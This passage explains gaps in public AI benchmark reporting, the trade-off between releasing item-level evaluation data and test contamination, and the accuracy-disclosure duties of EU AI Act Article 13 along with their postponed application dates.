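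Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the program didn't process, but a reader who relies on public databases usually can't tell which operating conditions produced a score.

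The format can show a breakdown only if the original evaluator made one. Releasing item-level data lets others make new ones, and *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository for such data. But publishing the questions makes contamination more likely, so NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private. An evaluator can publish the marks and condition labels while showing the questions only to auditors. Outsiders could then check whether a developer had chosen favourable breakdowns, although they couldn't look for conditions that nobody had labelled.

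#### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires part of this information for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The provider must supply organisations that use the system with instructions that state its expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for the specific people or groups on whom the organisation will use the system.

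These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its supplier would have no duty under Article 13 and the retailer would have to ask for the information in its contract.

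Article 13 does not specify which conditions to test or how many trials to run, and it does not require providers to publish item-level results. A provider that has tested few conditions will know of few circumstances that affect accuracy, but it must still disclose those it could have foreseen. General-purpose models come under separate rules. NAAIMES notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real conditions.
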